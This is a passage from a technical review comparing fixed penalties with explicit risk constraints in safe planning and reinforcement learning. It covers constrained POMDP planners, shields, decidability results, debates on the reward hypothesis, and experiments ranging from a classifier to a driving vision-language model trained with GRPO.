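| Problem | CGCP: reward (violations) | CGCP with replanning: reward (violations) | ARCS: reward (violations) |
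| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tunnel example | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Tiger with a budget for listening | −1.69 (75%) | −2.98 (14%) | −5.75 (0%) |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

In the three-tunnel problem, CGCP went through the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after observing rocks there. ARCS never used that tunnel and chose between the other two according to its observations.

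ARCS earned 2% less reward than CGCP on the smaller RockSample grid, 39% less on the larger one and 36% less in the three tunnels. Ho and colleagues describe its rewards as generally competitive, which is fair only for the smaller grid. The stricter requirement probably explains some of the lost reward, and the weaker search the rest. With a limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS reached 14.9 on the smaller RockSample grid in 300 seconds, while an ordinary POMDP solver reached 23.9.

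A rover can also exceed its budget despite a 0% violation rate, because the remaining budget falls by the expected cost, not the actual cost. Entering a tunnel after a "clear" reading uses 2 units of budget, even if the rover then hits rocks and incurs a cost of 10, which exceeds the budget of 5. Ho and colleagues accept this because the excess comes only from uncertainty about the state. For applications that need a limit on probability or on bad outcomes, they suggest applying such limits recursively in the same way.

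### Two prices for two decisions

Planners that search while the robot is operating can also be short-sighted. The tree search of Lee and colleagues adjusts a single Lagrange multiplier λ according to the expected cost at the start of the tree, then uses it for every decision in the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can cause the problem. In the paper's example, a large multiplier leads the search to a cautious option with little reward, and a small one leads it to an option that exceeds the budget. The search fails to explore the best permitted sequence of two actions, which lies between these options.

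The damaged building has the same structure if the robot decides first whether to enter and then whether to go upstairs. For the planner to choose the ground-floor search, λ must be below 40 at the door and above 55 inside. No single value meets both conditions, but the planner could use 30 at the door and 60 inside.

Stocco and colleagues therefore give each history in the search tree its own multiplier. A new history starts with the multiplier of the history before it. The multiplier then rises if the estimated cost ahead exceeds the remaining budget and falls if it doesn't. The remaining budget follows the same rule as in an RC-POMDP, and they note that planners could use their method for RC-POMDPs.

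In one test, an agent unsure of its position had to find a well-lit area, work out where it was, and then reach a goal without entering a costly region. The largest safe first step towards the light was five units. The search with separate multipliers spent 63% of its simulations on that step and chose it in 82% of runs, compared with 49% and 65% for the search with one multiplier. It went over budget in 2% of runs rather than 10%, with no clear difference in reward.

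In a version of the tiger problem, using separate multipliers instead of one reduced the share of runs over budget from 59% to 27%, but the average reward fell from −4.83 to −16.17. The average cost fell from 0.66 to 0.30, against a limit of 0.9. Both versions therefore met the limit on average, and the one with separate multipliers exceeded it in fewer runs because it used even less of its budget.

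The third test, on storing carbon dioxide underground, allowed no leakage. Eight of ten runs with one multiplier broke this limit, as did nine of ten with several, though the average cost was only about 0.001. Stocco and colleagues explain that one large multiplier is enough when no cost is allowed, which agrees with the theorems on zero risk. But neither version guarantees safety if the search stops early.

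A planner that stops early can also underestimate risk. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in which an earlier algorithm, RAO*, treats an unexplored state as risk-free. It estimates a policy's risk at 1/4, within the limit of 2/3, when the true risk is 3/4. Their own planner assumes that every unexplored future fails, and lowers its risk estimate only when it finds one that succeeds. The estimate is therefore never too low, however early the search stops.

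### Blocking actions that may lead to harm

If the designer permits no risk at all, every branch must be safe, because risks can't be negative and so average to zero only if each one is zero. Junges and colleagues require the agent to reach the goal and avoid every bad state almost surely, meaning with probability 1. They compute a *winning region*, a set of beliefs from which some policy meets this requirement. A *shield* then blocks every action that might take the agent out of this region and leaves all other choices to the agent.

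Suppose a robot stands in front of a one-way door. Behind it are two rooms that look the same, and the robot can't tell which one it will enter. In one room the left exit leads to the goal and the right exit to an open shaft. In the other room the exits are reversed. Going through the door does no immediate harm, but a shield blocks the robot from doing so because either exit might then lead to the shaft. If the robot has a lamp that reveals which room it is in, the shield lets the robot through and blocks both exits until the robot has used the lamp.

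Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combine such shields with agents that learn by trial and error. Like the almost-sure requirement, the shield depends only on which transitions and observations are possible. Guaranteeing that the agent both stays safe and reaches the goal requires an exact list of possible transitions. For safety alone, the list can include transitions that never happen, but it must include all those that do. A model that leaves out wheels slipping on a wet floor could therefore make the shield unsafe.

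A shield that only avoids bad states may block every action, so Carr and colleagues also require that the goal remain reachable. The agent is then guaranteed to reach the goal eventually if it keeps trying every allowed action, for instance by giving each one a positive probability, but there is no upper limit on how many steps this takes. In one test world, an agent that chose at random reached the goal in only 8% of runs with the shield and 1% without it.

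Carr and colleagues trained agents in six grid worlds, most of which had penalties for bad outcomes. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation, and violations continued after training. With the shield there were none. Agents that lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes had 1,867 violations during training, and those that lost it gradually had 27. The agents had evidently learned much of what the shield enforced, but they were guaranteed to avoid violations only while the shield was active.

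Shields help little when some risk is unavoidable. If rocks might block both of the rover's tunnels, a shield can't show which is less dangerous. The same is true of the medical robot, whose options both carry a risk of death. Even when safety can be guaranteed, a shield may be too strict. In one of Carr and colleagues' test worlds, the shield blocked actions with a very low probability of collision, which they note could reduce performance.

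Replacing zero risk with a limit such as 0.1 would break this simple scheme. Two actions with a risk of 0.06 each are acceptable on their own, but if the risks are independent, taking both gives a total risk of about 0.116, which is over the limit. Whether an action is allowed then depends on what else the agent does during the run. Junges and colleagues note that a largest winning region exists for requirements with probability one, but not for other thresholds.

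### What an algorithm can decide

Explicit safety requirements can be very hard to compute with, but so can expected reward. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right answer for every instance.

| Question about a POMDP | Difficulty |
| --- | --- |
| Can a policy reach the goal with probability one and bad states with probability zero? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a policy stay safe forever with a probability above 0.9? | undecidable |
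| Can a policy reach the goal within 50 steps with a probability above 0.9? | decidable |
| Which policy has the highest expected reward over an endless run? | undecidable |

Deciding whether a policy can meet the almost-sure requirement is EXPTIME-complete, so it is solvable but takes exponential time in the worst case. The planner has to consider sets of possible states, and a POMDP with 30 states has about a billion such sets. A policy may also need exponential memory to distinguish the relevant ones. Junges and colleagues reduce the work by looking for simple policies and gradually extending the winning region. Their method handled models with billions of sets, but it may miss part of the region, and the shield then blocks some safe actions.

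For the second question, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if some policy stays safe with a probability above the threshold, then so does a controller with finite memory. Their proof uses the set W of beliefs from which a policy can stay safe forever with probability one:

1. A run that stays safe forever reaches W with probability one. The policy therefore reaches W safely with a probability above the threshold.
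2. For some finite number of steps, the probability of reaching W safely within that many steps is already above the threshold.
3. The controller only has to remember what happened during those steps. Once in W, it can switch to a finite-memory policy that stays safe with probability one.

Checking a given controller takes polynomial time, so an algorithm that tries ever larger controllers will find a suitable one if any exists. If none exists, the algorithm runs forever, and the designer can never tell whether a slightly larger controller would have worked.

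A fixed number of steps makes the problem decidable because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to check. But their number grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are about 2 billion deterministic policies for five steps and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten, so practical methods have to avoid checking them one by one.

The undecidability of the safety question is no reason to prefer a penalty, because the equivalent penalty problem is also undecidable. If the only reward is −1 at the first violation and there is no discounting, a policy's expected total reward is minus its probability of a violation. Deciding whether some policy can score above −0.1 is therefore the same problem as deciding whether some policy can stay safe with probability above 0.9.

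Discounting makes approximation possible because rewards far in the future hardly count. But this also helps with constraints if they apply to discounted totals. Chatterjee and colleagues reduce their infinite-horizon constrained problem to one with a fixed number of steps by accepting a small error in both the reward and the threshold. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95, and an error of 0.01, their formula gives 162 steps.

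A constraint makes some problems harder, as Khonji and colleagues showed for two-step plans, but the easier penalized problem may have a different solution.

### Requirements that no policy can meet

Suppose the designer of the medical robot sets a limit of 1% on the risk of death. Treating the patient carries a risk of 2% and doing nothing carries a risk of 20%, so neither complies. The outcome then depends on the planning method:

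| Method | What it returns | How the designer finds out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed penalty | the policy with the highest return | only by measuring the risk separately |
| Search for a multiplier | a policy above the limit | the multiplier keeps rising |
| ARCS | the action with the lowest expected cost | the guarantee covers zero steps |
| Chatterjee and colleagues' planner | the policy with the lowest risk found | the planner can report that it missed the limit |
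| Complete almost-sure check | no policy | the initial belief is outside the winning region |
| Search through ever larger controllers | nothing | the search never ends |

With a large enough penalty, the robot treats the patient. Chatterjee and colleagues' planner would recommend the same, but it can also warn that the 1% limit is out of reach. This warning means only that the planner found no policy within the limit, and more computing time might still reveal one. ARCS can sometimes prove that none exists, because it also calculates a lower bound on the cost of every policy. If this bound exceeds the remaining budget, no policy complies from that point on.

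A strict limit doesn't specify what the robot should do once it can't comply. Ho and colleagues encountered this problem when they reimplemented Kim and colleagues' planner for their comparison. Whenever the remaining budget became negative, the planner's optimization problem had no solution, and the original paper gave no rule for this case. Ho and colleagues had the planner take the action with the lowest cost.

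The same gap appears after an unlucky accident. If the rover has already incurred a cost of 10 against a strict budget of 5 for the whole run, every continuation breaks the limit, whether it hits one more rock or ten. A penalty for each rock hit would still give the rover a reason to avoid the rest. A designer who uses an explicit limit therefore needs a second rule for when the limit cannot be met. ARCS minimizes expected cost in that case, and Chatterjee and colleagues' planner minimizes risk. Following either rule amounts to solving an unconstrained POMDP with a penalty for harm and no reward for the task.

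## Whether a safety requirement can be a reward at all

Many reinforcement learning researchers assume that a reward can express any goal. Richard Sutton proposed this *reward hypothesis* in 2004, stating that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, every safety requirement can be expressed by some reward, even where fixed values of P and R fail. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. Limits on risk violate some of these conditions, and people disagree about whether that counts against the hypothesis or against the limits.

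### From preferences to rewards

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking that compares any two lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The environment does not affect the ranking, only which lotteries the agent can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the lottery it leads to is always at least as good as the other's.

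The first four conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. For any lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with C in the same proportion never changes which of the two is better.
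- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms exactly when one can give each history a number, its utility u, so that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility.

A utility is not yet a reward, because it belongs to a whole history. One could define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up correctly, but each may depend on everything that has happened. The rewards in standard planning problems depend only on the current step, and for that Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this condition, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever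 the histories are. The utility then has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold. In a POMDP, the designer can rank histories of hidden states and actions, and the reward is then a function of the state and action.

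The inspection robot's utility violates the fifth condition if the designer subtracts 100 from the utility of any run that exceeds the radiation budget of 3 units. With no earlier exposure, the pump room (reward 10, exposure 2) is better than the control room (reward 6, exposure 1). After a corridor that adds 2 units, the control room is better, because going to the pump room would exceed the budget. Adding the same first step to both options has reversed their order, and multiplying the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that. The four axioms still hold, since every history has a definite utility. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer's states to carry extra information, such as a counter, so the fifth condition can be met by recording the remaining budget in the state.

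### Where safety requirements break the axioms

Suppose the designer of the rescue robot gives safety strict priority, so that a plan with less risk is always better and reward only decides between plans with equal risk. Searching an open courtyard (no risk, reward 2) is then better than waiting outside (no risk, reward 0), which is better than searching every floor (risk 0.3, reward 15). This ranking violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the courtyard and the full search to be as good as waiting. No mixture is, because the courtyard alone is better than waiting, and even a one in a million chance of searching every floor adds some risk, which makes the mixture worse. The ranking still satisfies independence, because mixing the same third plan into two plans in the same proportion adds the same risk and the same reward to both.

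A finite penalty can still enforce zero risk when there are finitely many policies, because it only has to rank the right policy first. It still misranks lotteries whose risk is too small for the penalty to outweigh their reward. In the tiger problem with free listening, the agent can obtain such lotteries, so every finite penalty fails there.

A chance constraint breaks independence as well. Take a risk limit of 0.10 and three options:

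| Option | Risk | Reward | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 4 | yes |
| B | 0 | 3 | yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0 | no |
| Half A, half C | 0.11 | 2 | no |
| Half B, half C | 0.06 | 1.5 | yes |

A ranks above B because both comply and A earns more. Mixing each with C reverses the order, because only the mixture with B complies. With a penalty P, A scores 1 − 0.1P more than B, and the mixture with A scores 0.5 − 0.05P more than the mixture with B, which is half as much. Both differences are positive when P is below 10 and negative when P is above 10, so no penalty can reproduce the reversal.

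The same options also violate continuity. A alone is better than B, but any mixture of A with C exceeds the 0.10 limit, so it is worse than B. Arzac (1974) noted in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* that a fixed limit on an investor's risk of ruin violates both axioms. Bowling and colleagues make the same claim about limits on expected cost, although their continuity example mixes B with C, whereas the axiom is about mixing A with C.

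Broken independence also explains why a lottery helped in the damaged building. On its own, the ground-floor search ranks above the full search, because only the ground-floor search keeps the risk within 0.1. The ranking reverses when each search is mixed with waiting outside, with a 1/3 chance of searching and a 2/3 chance of waiting. The mixture with the full search then earns 5 on average at a risk of 0.1, while the mixture with the ground-floor search earns 1.33 at a risk of 0.033. A lottery is never better than the best plan in it for an agent that maximises expected utility, so if the best policy has to be random, the ranking cannot come from expected utility.

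If histories contain only states and actions, the cup requirement fails even earlier, because it does not rank lotteries over those histories. Using the left hand leads to the same lottery, with a cup in 90% of runs and a collision in 10%, whether the sensor works or is useless. Yet the requirement permits using the hand in one case and forbids it in the other.

Including the sensor readings in the histories turns the requirement into a ranking, but the ranking breaks independence. Let C be a run in which the left hand always gets the cup and the sensor always shows "no cup". The right hand is better than the left, because only the right hand complies. If the robot faces an even mixture of the ordinary left-hand attempt and C, and can't tell which it is in, the probability it assigns to a collision after "no cup" falls from 0.28 to 0.056. This mixture complies, and it succeeds in 95% of runs,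 compared with 92.5% for an even mixture of the right hand and C. The two mixtures collide equally often, so the left-hand mixture is better.

### Tasks that no reward captures

The axioms concern all conceivable lotteries, including many that no policy could bring about. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) instead study what a reward can express in a single, known environment. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of runs of a fixed length. They assume a visible state, finitely many states and actions, and deterministic policies. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they are all optimal from the starting state and every other policy earns strictly less. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov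 reward (one that ignores earlier history) can capture.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. In a concrete version, a robot visits two valves in turn and must leave exactly one of them open. The state records only which valve the robot is at. Write o₁ and c₁ for the rewards for opening and closing the first valve, and o₂ and c₂ for the second, after any discounting:

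- acceptable policies earn o₁ + c₂ and c₁ + o₂
- unacceptable policies earn o₁ + o₂ and c₁ + c₂

The two acceptable policies together earn the same total reward as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't each earn more than either unacceptable policy. The same problem arises for a robot that may move in any direction on a grid but must never change direction.

The theorem matters when a designer wants to keep all the acceptable policies available, for instance to choose among them using a separate task reward. If one acceptable policy is enough, the designer can reward opening the first valve and closing the second.

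Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists. They ran one on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

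Limits can capture the valve task without any change to the state, by requiring the number of open valves to be at least 1 and at most 1. The two rewards are this number and its negative, each with its own threshold. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, can be characterised by a reward with several components.

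Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a higher standard. For them a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the right order, including the bad ones. They again assume a visible state, and they reach three main results:

- **Several objectives.** If a ranking depends on several expected returns, a single reward can reproduce it only if the ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of them. Strict priority fails unless the rewards below the first one that matters are trivial, equivalent to it or its opposite. Maximising one return while keeping another at or above a threshold fails too, unless the two rewards rank policies identically, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it.
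- **Aversion to risk.** Suppose the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order. The return under one is then a positive multiple of the return under the other, plus a constant. An agent that should prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing could maximise the expected square root of its return, but no second reward has that square root as its own return.
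- **Abilities.** Some instructions concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In any one environment, some reward gives the right ranking of policies. No single reward does so in every environment, unless the instruction makes no real use of what is possible there.

The result on abilities covers a common kind of safety instruction. Skalse and Abate suggest telling a robot to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one. If the simulator used to train the robot underestimates some danger, this instruction leaves a safety margin that a penalty on only the unsafe states does not.

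The result on risk has an exception that resembles the inspection robot's counter. If the state records the whole history, so that no state can occur in two different runs, the designer can give a reward at the end of each run equal to any function of the return. Skalse and Abate object that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would stop working in a different environment.

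These theorems count against penalties less than it may seem, because ranking all policies correctly is a demanding standard for a reward. Skalse and Abate point out that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a reward that makes it optimal. In the damaged building, the designer could give the robot a reward of 100 for choosing the ground-floor search. That works only because the designer already knows which plan is right, as with the penalty for using the left hand. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because solvers rarely find the optimum in complex environments, so a reward must also rank the policies they do find. This is a good reason to want more than a correct optimum, though few designers will care how a reward ranks two policies that both break the limit by a wide margin.

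### The case for stating a price

Anyone who accepts the axioms can turn the argument around and blame the limit. Arzac does so with a result by Harry Markowitz. Suppose an investor cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin, and accepts the axioms. The investor must then rank portfolios by

expected wealth + c · Pr(ruin)

for some constant c, which is negative if ruin is bad. This is a fixed penalty. On this view the penalty encoding is the only consistent way to combine reward and risk, and the plans it can't select are plans that nobody should want.

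Arzac's example has three portfolios, with ruin probabilities of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 and expected wealth of 0.89, 0.97 and 1.12. Tossing a coin to choose between the first and third gives the same ruin probability as the middle portfolio, 0.55, but a higher expected wealth, 1.005, so no penalty for ruin selects the middle one. The successors of Undurti and How treat this as a failure of the penalty, but Arzac excludes the middle portfolio as inefficient, even if the investor cannot choose by coin toss.

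His reasoning applies to the damaged building. Sending the robot to the ground floor implies a penalty of at most 40 per unit of risk, but refusing to send it to the other floors implies a penalty of at least 55. No single penalty satisfies both. Expected utility also doesn't allow the penalty per unit to rise as risk accumulates, because the robot's destruction is equally bad however likely it was.

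A fixed limit also means that no benefit can compensate for exceeding it. With a limit of 0.1, a plan with a risk of 0.101 is unacceptable even if it would find a thousand times as many survivors. Few people would defend that, and Arzac notes that advocates of chance constraints concede that the limit they choose may depend on what it costs in expected wealth. If so, the limit reflects an unstated trade-off between risk and expected wealth.

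Breaking the axioms also causes practical problems. Independence implies a weaker condition that Bowling and colleagues call *sequential consistency*: the better continuation after a history should be the same whether that history has already happened or is still only possible. They compare violating this condition to preferring $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days, but taking the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. They find the condition much harder to reject than independence, and expected-cost limits violate it. For example, the rover plans to enter tunnel A after "rocky", then turns away when it replans. Limits can also give information a negative value, as in Blau's dilemma.

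### The case for stating a limit

The argument for using penalties assumes that the designer knows how large each penalty should be. The completeness axiom requires the designer to prefer one lottery in every pair or be indifferent between them, even when the choice trades a patient's death against minutes saved. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals that involve incomparable values, which cannot be ranked against each other, or incommensurable values, which cannot be measured on a common scale. The paper also quotes earlier work by Littman and others on how hard it is to quantify even small harms by putting "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

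In a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári argues that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. His examples include a driverless car balancing safety, efficiency and comfort, and a government that wants to contain a virus without stopping the economy. He reads the reward hypothesis mainly as advice to study problems with one objective, because research will progress fastest on them. That could be sound advice even if many real tasks have several objectives.

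A designer can also check whether a robot stays within a limit. If the limit on collisions is 1% and the robot collides 200 times in 10,000 runs, it has exceeded the limit. The designer couldn't tell from that count that a collision penalty of 500 should have been 700. Roy, Girgis and colleagues also turn to constraints in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, after showing examples of trained agents, including some from the game company Ubisoft, that behaved in ways nobody had foreseen.

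For a designer who mainly worries about harm, a risk limit is safer to get slightly wrong than a penalty. If the designer of the rescue robot sets the limit at 0.12 instead of 0.10, the risk is at most 0.12. Setting the penalty at 45 instead of 55 raises the risk from 0 to 0.3. A slightly wrong limit can still lose a lot of reward. At 0.09, the best single plan earns 0 instead of 4. If the harm is purely financial, such as damage to the wheels of a hundred replaceable rovers, the designer can base the penalty on the price, and a limit is an unnecessary restriction.

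The sequential consistency objection applies to a limit that averages over branches. In Ho and colleagues' recursive version, what the rover may do after "rocky" does not depend on what it would have done after "clear", so it has no reason to abandon its plan.

The axioms describe preferences, but a limit may instead restrict what somebody is allowed to do. A shopper with £100 doesn't violate any axiom by refusing to spend £101. Suppose that the designer of the rescue robot would set a penalty of 30 per unit of risk, but a regulator forbids any single plan with a risk above 0.1. The designer would prefer the robot to search every floor, which is worth 6 after the penalty. The rule excludes that plan, so the robot searches only the ground floor, which is worth 1 and still beats waiting outside. The apparent contradiction between a penalty of at most 40 and one of at least 55 disappears, because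 the regulator's rule, rather than the designer's preference, excluded the other floors.

The regulator would withdraw the designer's licence because of the plan's calculated risk, whether or not debris ever hit the robot. A penalty on the state "destroyed" can't represent that, and neither can any other reward on the states of the building. This is true even if the designer obeys the rule only to avoid losing the licence, and even if that loss can be given a numerical penalty.

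Arzac proposes computing the best plan for every possible limit before choosing one. For the damaged building, the designer would see that raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.3 brings another 11 units of reward. If 0.1 was only a rough guess, the designer might then change it, or work out a penalty to use instead. If a regulator set the limit, the designer could report the lost reward to the regulator but would still have to plan within 0.1.

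## Experiments comparing fixed penalties with explicit constraints

The counterexamples and theorems so far assume a planner that finds the best policy for its objective. Neural networks trained by trial and error rarely find it. If a trained robot crashes too often, the designer may have given it the wrong objective, or the training may have failed to optimise the right one. Replacing a penalty with a constraint corrects a wrong objective, but training with a constraint can also fail to find the best policy. Most published comparisons do not separate the two kinds of failure, and they differ in how thoroughly researchers searched for a good penalty.

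### Penalties of a single size

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, training agents on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball had to stay close to a target that kept jumping, without leaving a bounded region. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. Any violation ended the run.

Dalal and colleagues penalized the agent whenever it came within a set margin of the boundary. The penalty matched the size of the task's reward, at −1 for the ball and −1,000 for the spaceship. They trained ten agents with each of six margins between 0.08 and 0.23, where the ball's region is 1 unit wide. With every margin, a significant share of runs ended in a violation. The best margin differed from task to task, with no visible pattern.

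They compared this with a *safety layer*, which corrects each action before the agent carries it out. A network trained beforehand predicts how an action will change the distance to each boundary, and the layer makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the prediction within the limit. Suppose the ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.90, and a velocity of v moves the ball by 0.1v. If the policy chooses v = 1, which would move the ball to 0.95, the layer reduces v to 0.5. With the layer, none of the agents violated a constraint in any task, and they learned much faster.

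The layer had advantages besides the explicit limit. Its network had learned the effects of actions from 1,000 episodes of random movement per task, while the penalised agents had to learn them from their own crashes. The layer also suits systems where one or a few corrections are enough to avoid harm.

The penalty may also have been badly designed. In the spaceship tasks, results were worse with it than without it. This may be because the ship lost 1,000 at every step near a wall, while hitting the wall ended the run, so crashing could be the quickest way to stop the losses. Dalal and colleagues varied the margin but not the size of the penalty, and none of their six settings penalised only the crash.

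Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, also kept the size of the penalty constant. Their robot, which has six telescopic legs with wheels, has to stand up from a random pose. They wrote five reward functions, which differed mainly in whether they rewarded a good final pose, a good pose at every step or improvement since the previous step. All five included a penalty of 1 for falling over, and none got the robot to the target pose.

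The constrained version had no reward. It required each leg to end within 0.001 radians and 1 millimetre of its target, and the body to end level. It also required the probability of falling, hitting the floor with the body or swinging a leg too fast to be zero. Lagrange multipliers, which all started at zero, set the weights of these requirements during training. This version learned to stand up in simulation, and the policy then worked on the real robot.

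None of the five rewards included a term for floor contact, so the comparison changed the terms of the objective as well as their weights. The constraint on falling also works much like a penalty. Since the probability of a fall can't be less than zero, falls raise the multiplier and nothing lowers it. In effect, the robot receives a penalty that grows until it stops falling. Given the theorems on zero risk, a large enough fixed penalty might have had the same effect. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that no reward function could achieve the task, and their experiment is better evidence that good weights are hard to guess.

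### Sweeping the penalty itself

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared fixed penalties with an adaptive multiplier on a task with no agent or hidden state. A classifier sorts examples into two classes, and the average probability it assigns to the first class must be at least 70%. They trained it with each of 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, then with the adaptive multiplier, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier's updates.

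None of the 20 coefficients brought the average within one percentage point of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The adaptive multiplier reached the target with all but the five smallest of its 20 step sizes, which changed the multiplier too slowly. When the average was on target, the classifier was 84% accurate. With the coefficient that came closest, the average exceeded the requirement, but the classifier was only 74% accurate.

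According to a footnote, a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15, the coefficients on either side of the target, may well find one that works. If so, a suitable penalty exists here, but nobody knows it in advance. Halving that interval seven times would narrow it to a width of about 0.01.

Ramirez and colleagues also report searching for a penalty in another task, in which at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. The search took seven training runs to come within one percentage point of the limit, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. Updating the multiplier added about 5% to the running time in the first task and 2% in the second. A fair comparison of computing time would therefore count all the runs needed to find the penalty. The extra runs hardly matter for a classifier that trains in five seconds, but they would for a robot model that takes a day on dozens of processors.

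In reinforcement learning, the same penalty weight can have different effects under different training algorithms. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows this for GRPO, a method widely used to train language models. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times. It subtracts the average score of this group of attempts from each score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Attempts that score above average become more likely.

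One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with lava on a fifth of the cells. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and the experiment compared nine fixed weights, from 0 to 1, for the penalty for stepping on lava. When the algorithm added rewards and penalties and then standardised the sum, even a weight of 0.01 almost eliminated visits to lava. When it standardised rewards and penalties separately before adding them, visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agents reached the goal more often.

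A weight of 0.01 can have such a large effect when every attempt in a group reaches the goal. The attempts then differ only in their lava penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those differences to the same size whatever the weight. Standardising the signals separately preserves the weight of 0.01, but it penalises rare violations more heavily than common ones. If one attempt in 16 hits lava, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the gap between that attempt and the others becomes 1/0.24, or about 4.1. If half of them hit lava, the gap is only 2.

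A weight in an algorithm such as GRPO differs from the fixed penalty P in the theorems, so a designer who calculated a sufficient P and used it as the weight would be training on a different trade-off from the one P was calculated for.

### A wrong objective or a weak optimiser

Girgis and colleagues also trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan four seconds of driving, using a benchmark built from real traffic scenes. The task reward combined progress along the route with comfort and other measures. The constrained version required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes.

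They compared it with two sets of fixed weights. One gave 0.25 to each of the three requirements and to the task reward. The other, which they tuned after looking at the starting model's behaviour, gave 0.8 to staying on the drivable area, 0.1 to avoiding collisions, and 0.05 each to direction and the task reward. The table shows the results on real test scenes. For the GRPO rows, the algorithm standardised each signal separately. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks any requirement.

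| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 0.908 | 0.661 | 0.900 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| GRPO, tuned weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.971 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| GRPO, constraints | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.989 | 0.796 | 0.774 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.994 | 0.721 | 0.737 |

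PPO-Lagrangian adds adaptive multipliers to an older learning algorithm. Girgis and colleagues credit it to the 2019 Safety Gym report by Ray, Achiam and Amodei. Both constrained methods performed better than both sets of fixed weights. Training with the fixed weights made the starting model less safe, because it made more progress by meeting all three requirements less well.

This looks like a failure of the fixed-weight objective, but the numbers suggest otherwise. Under the tuned weights, the three requirements contribute this much to each policy's score:

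- GRPO with tuned weights: 0.1 × 0.932 + 0.8 × 0.765 + 0.05 × 0.971 = 0.754
- GRPO with constraints: 0.1 × 0.957 + 0.8 × 0.928 + 0.05 × 0.989 = 0.888

The task reward can add at most 0.05 to either score, so the constrained policy is better even under the tuned weights. Training with those weights failed to find it. A perfect optimiser using the same weights would have found a policy at least as good.

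The calculation uses test scenes rather than the training scenes, and standardising the signals separately changes the trade-off somewhat. But when the algorithm standardised the weighted sum instead, the requirements contributed only 0.647, which is worse still. The adaptive multipliers therefore seem to have helped mainly by guiding the training in this experiment. They put most of the weight on the drivable area early in training and shifted it to collisions once the car had learned to stay on the road.

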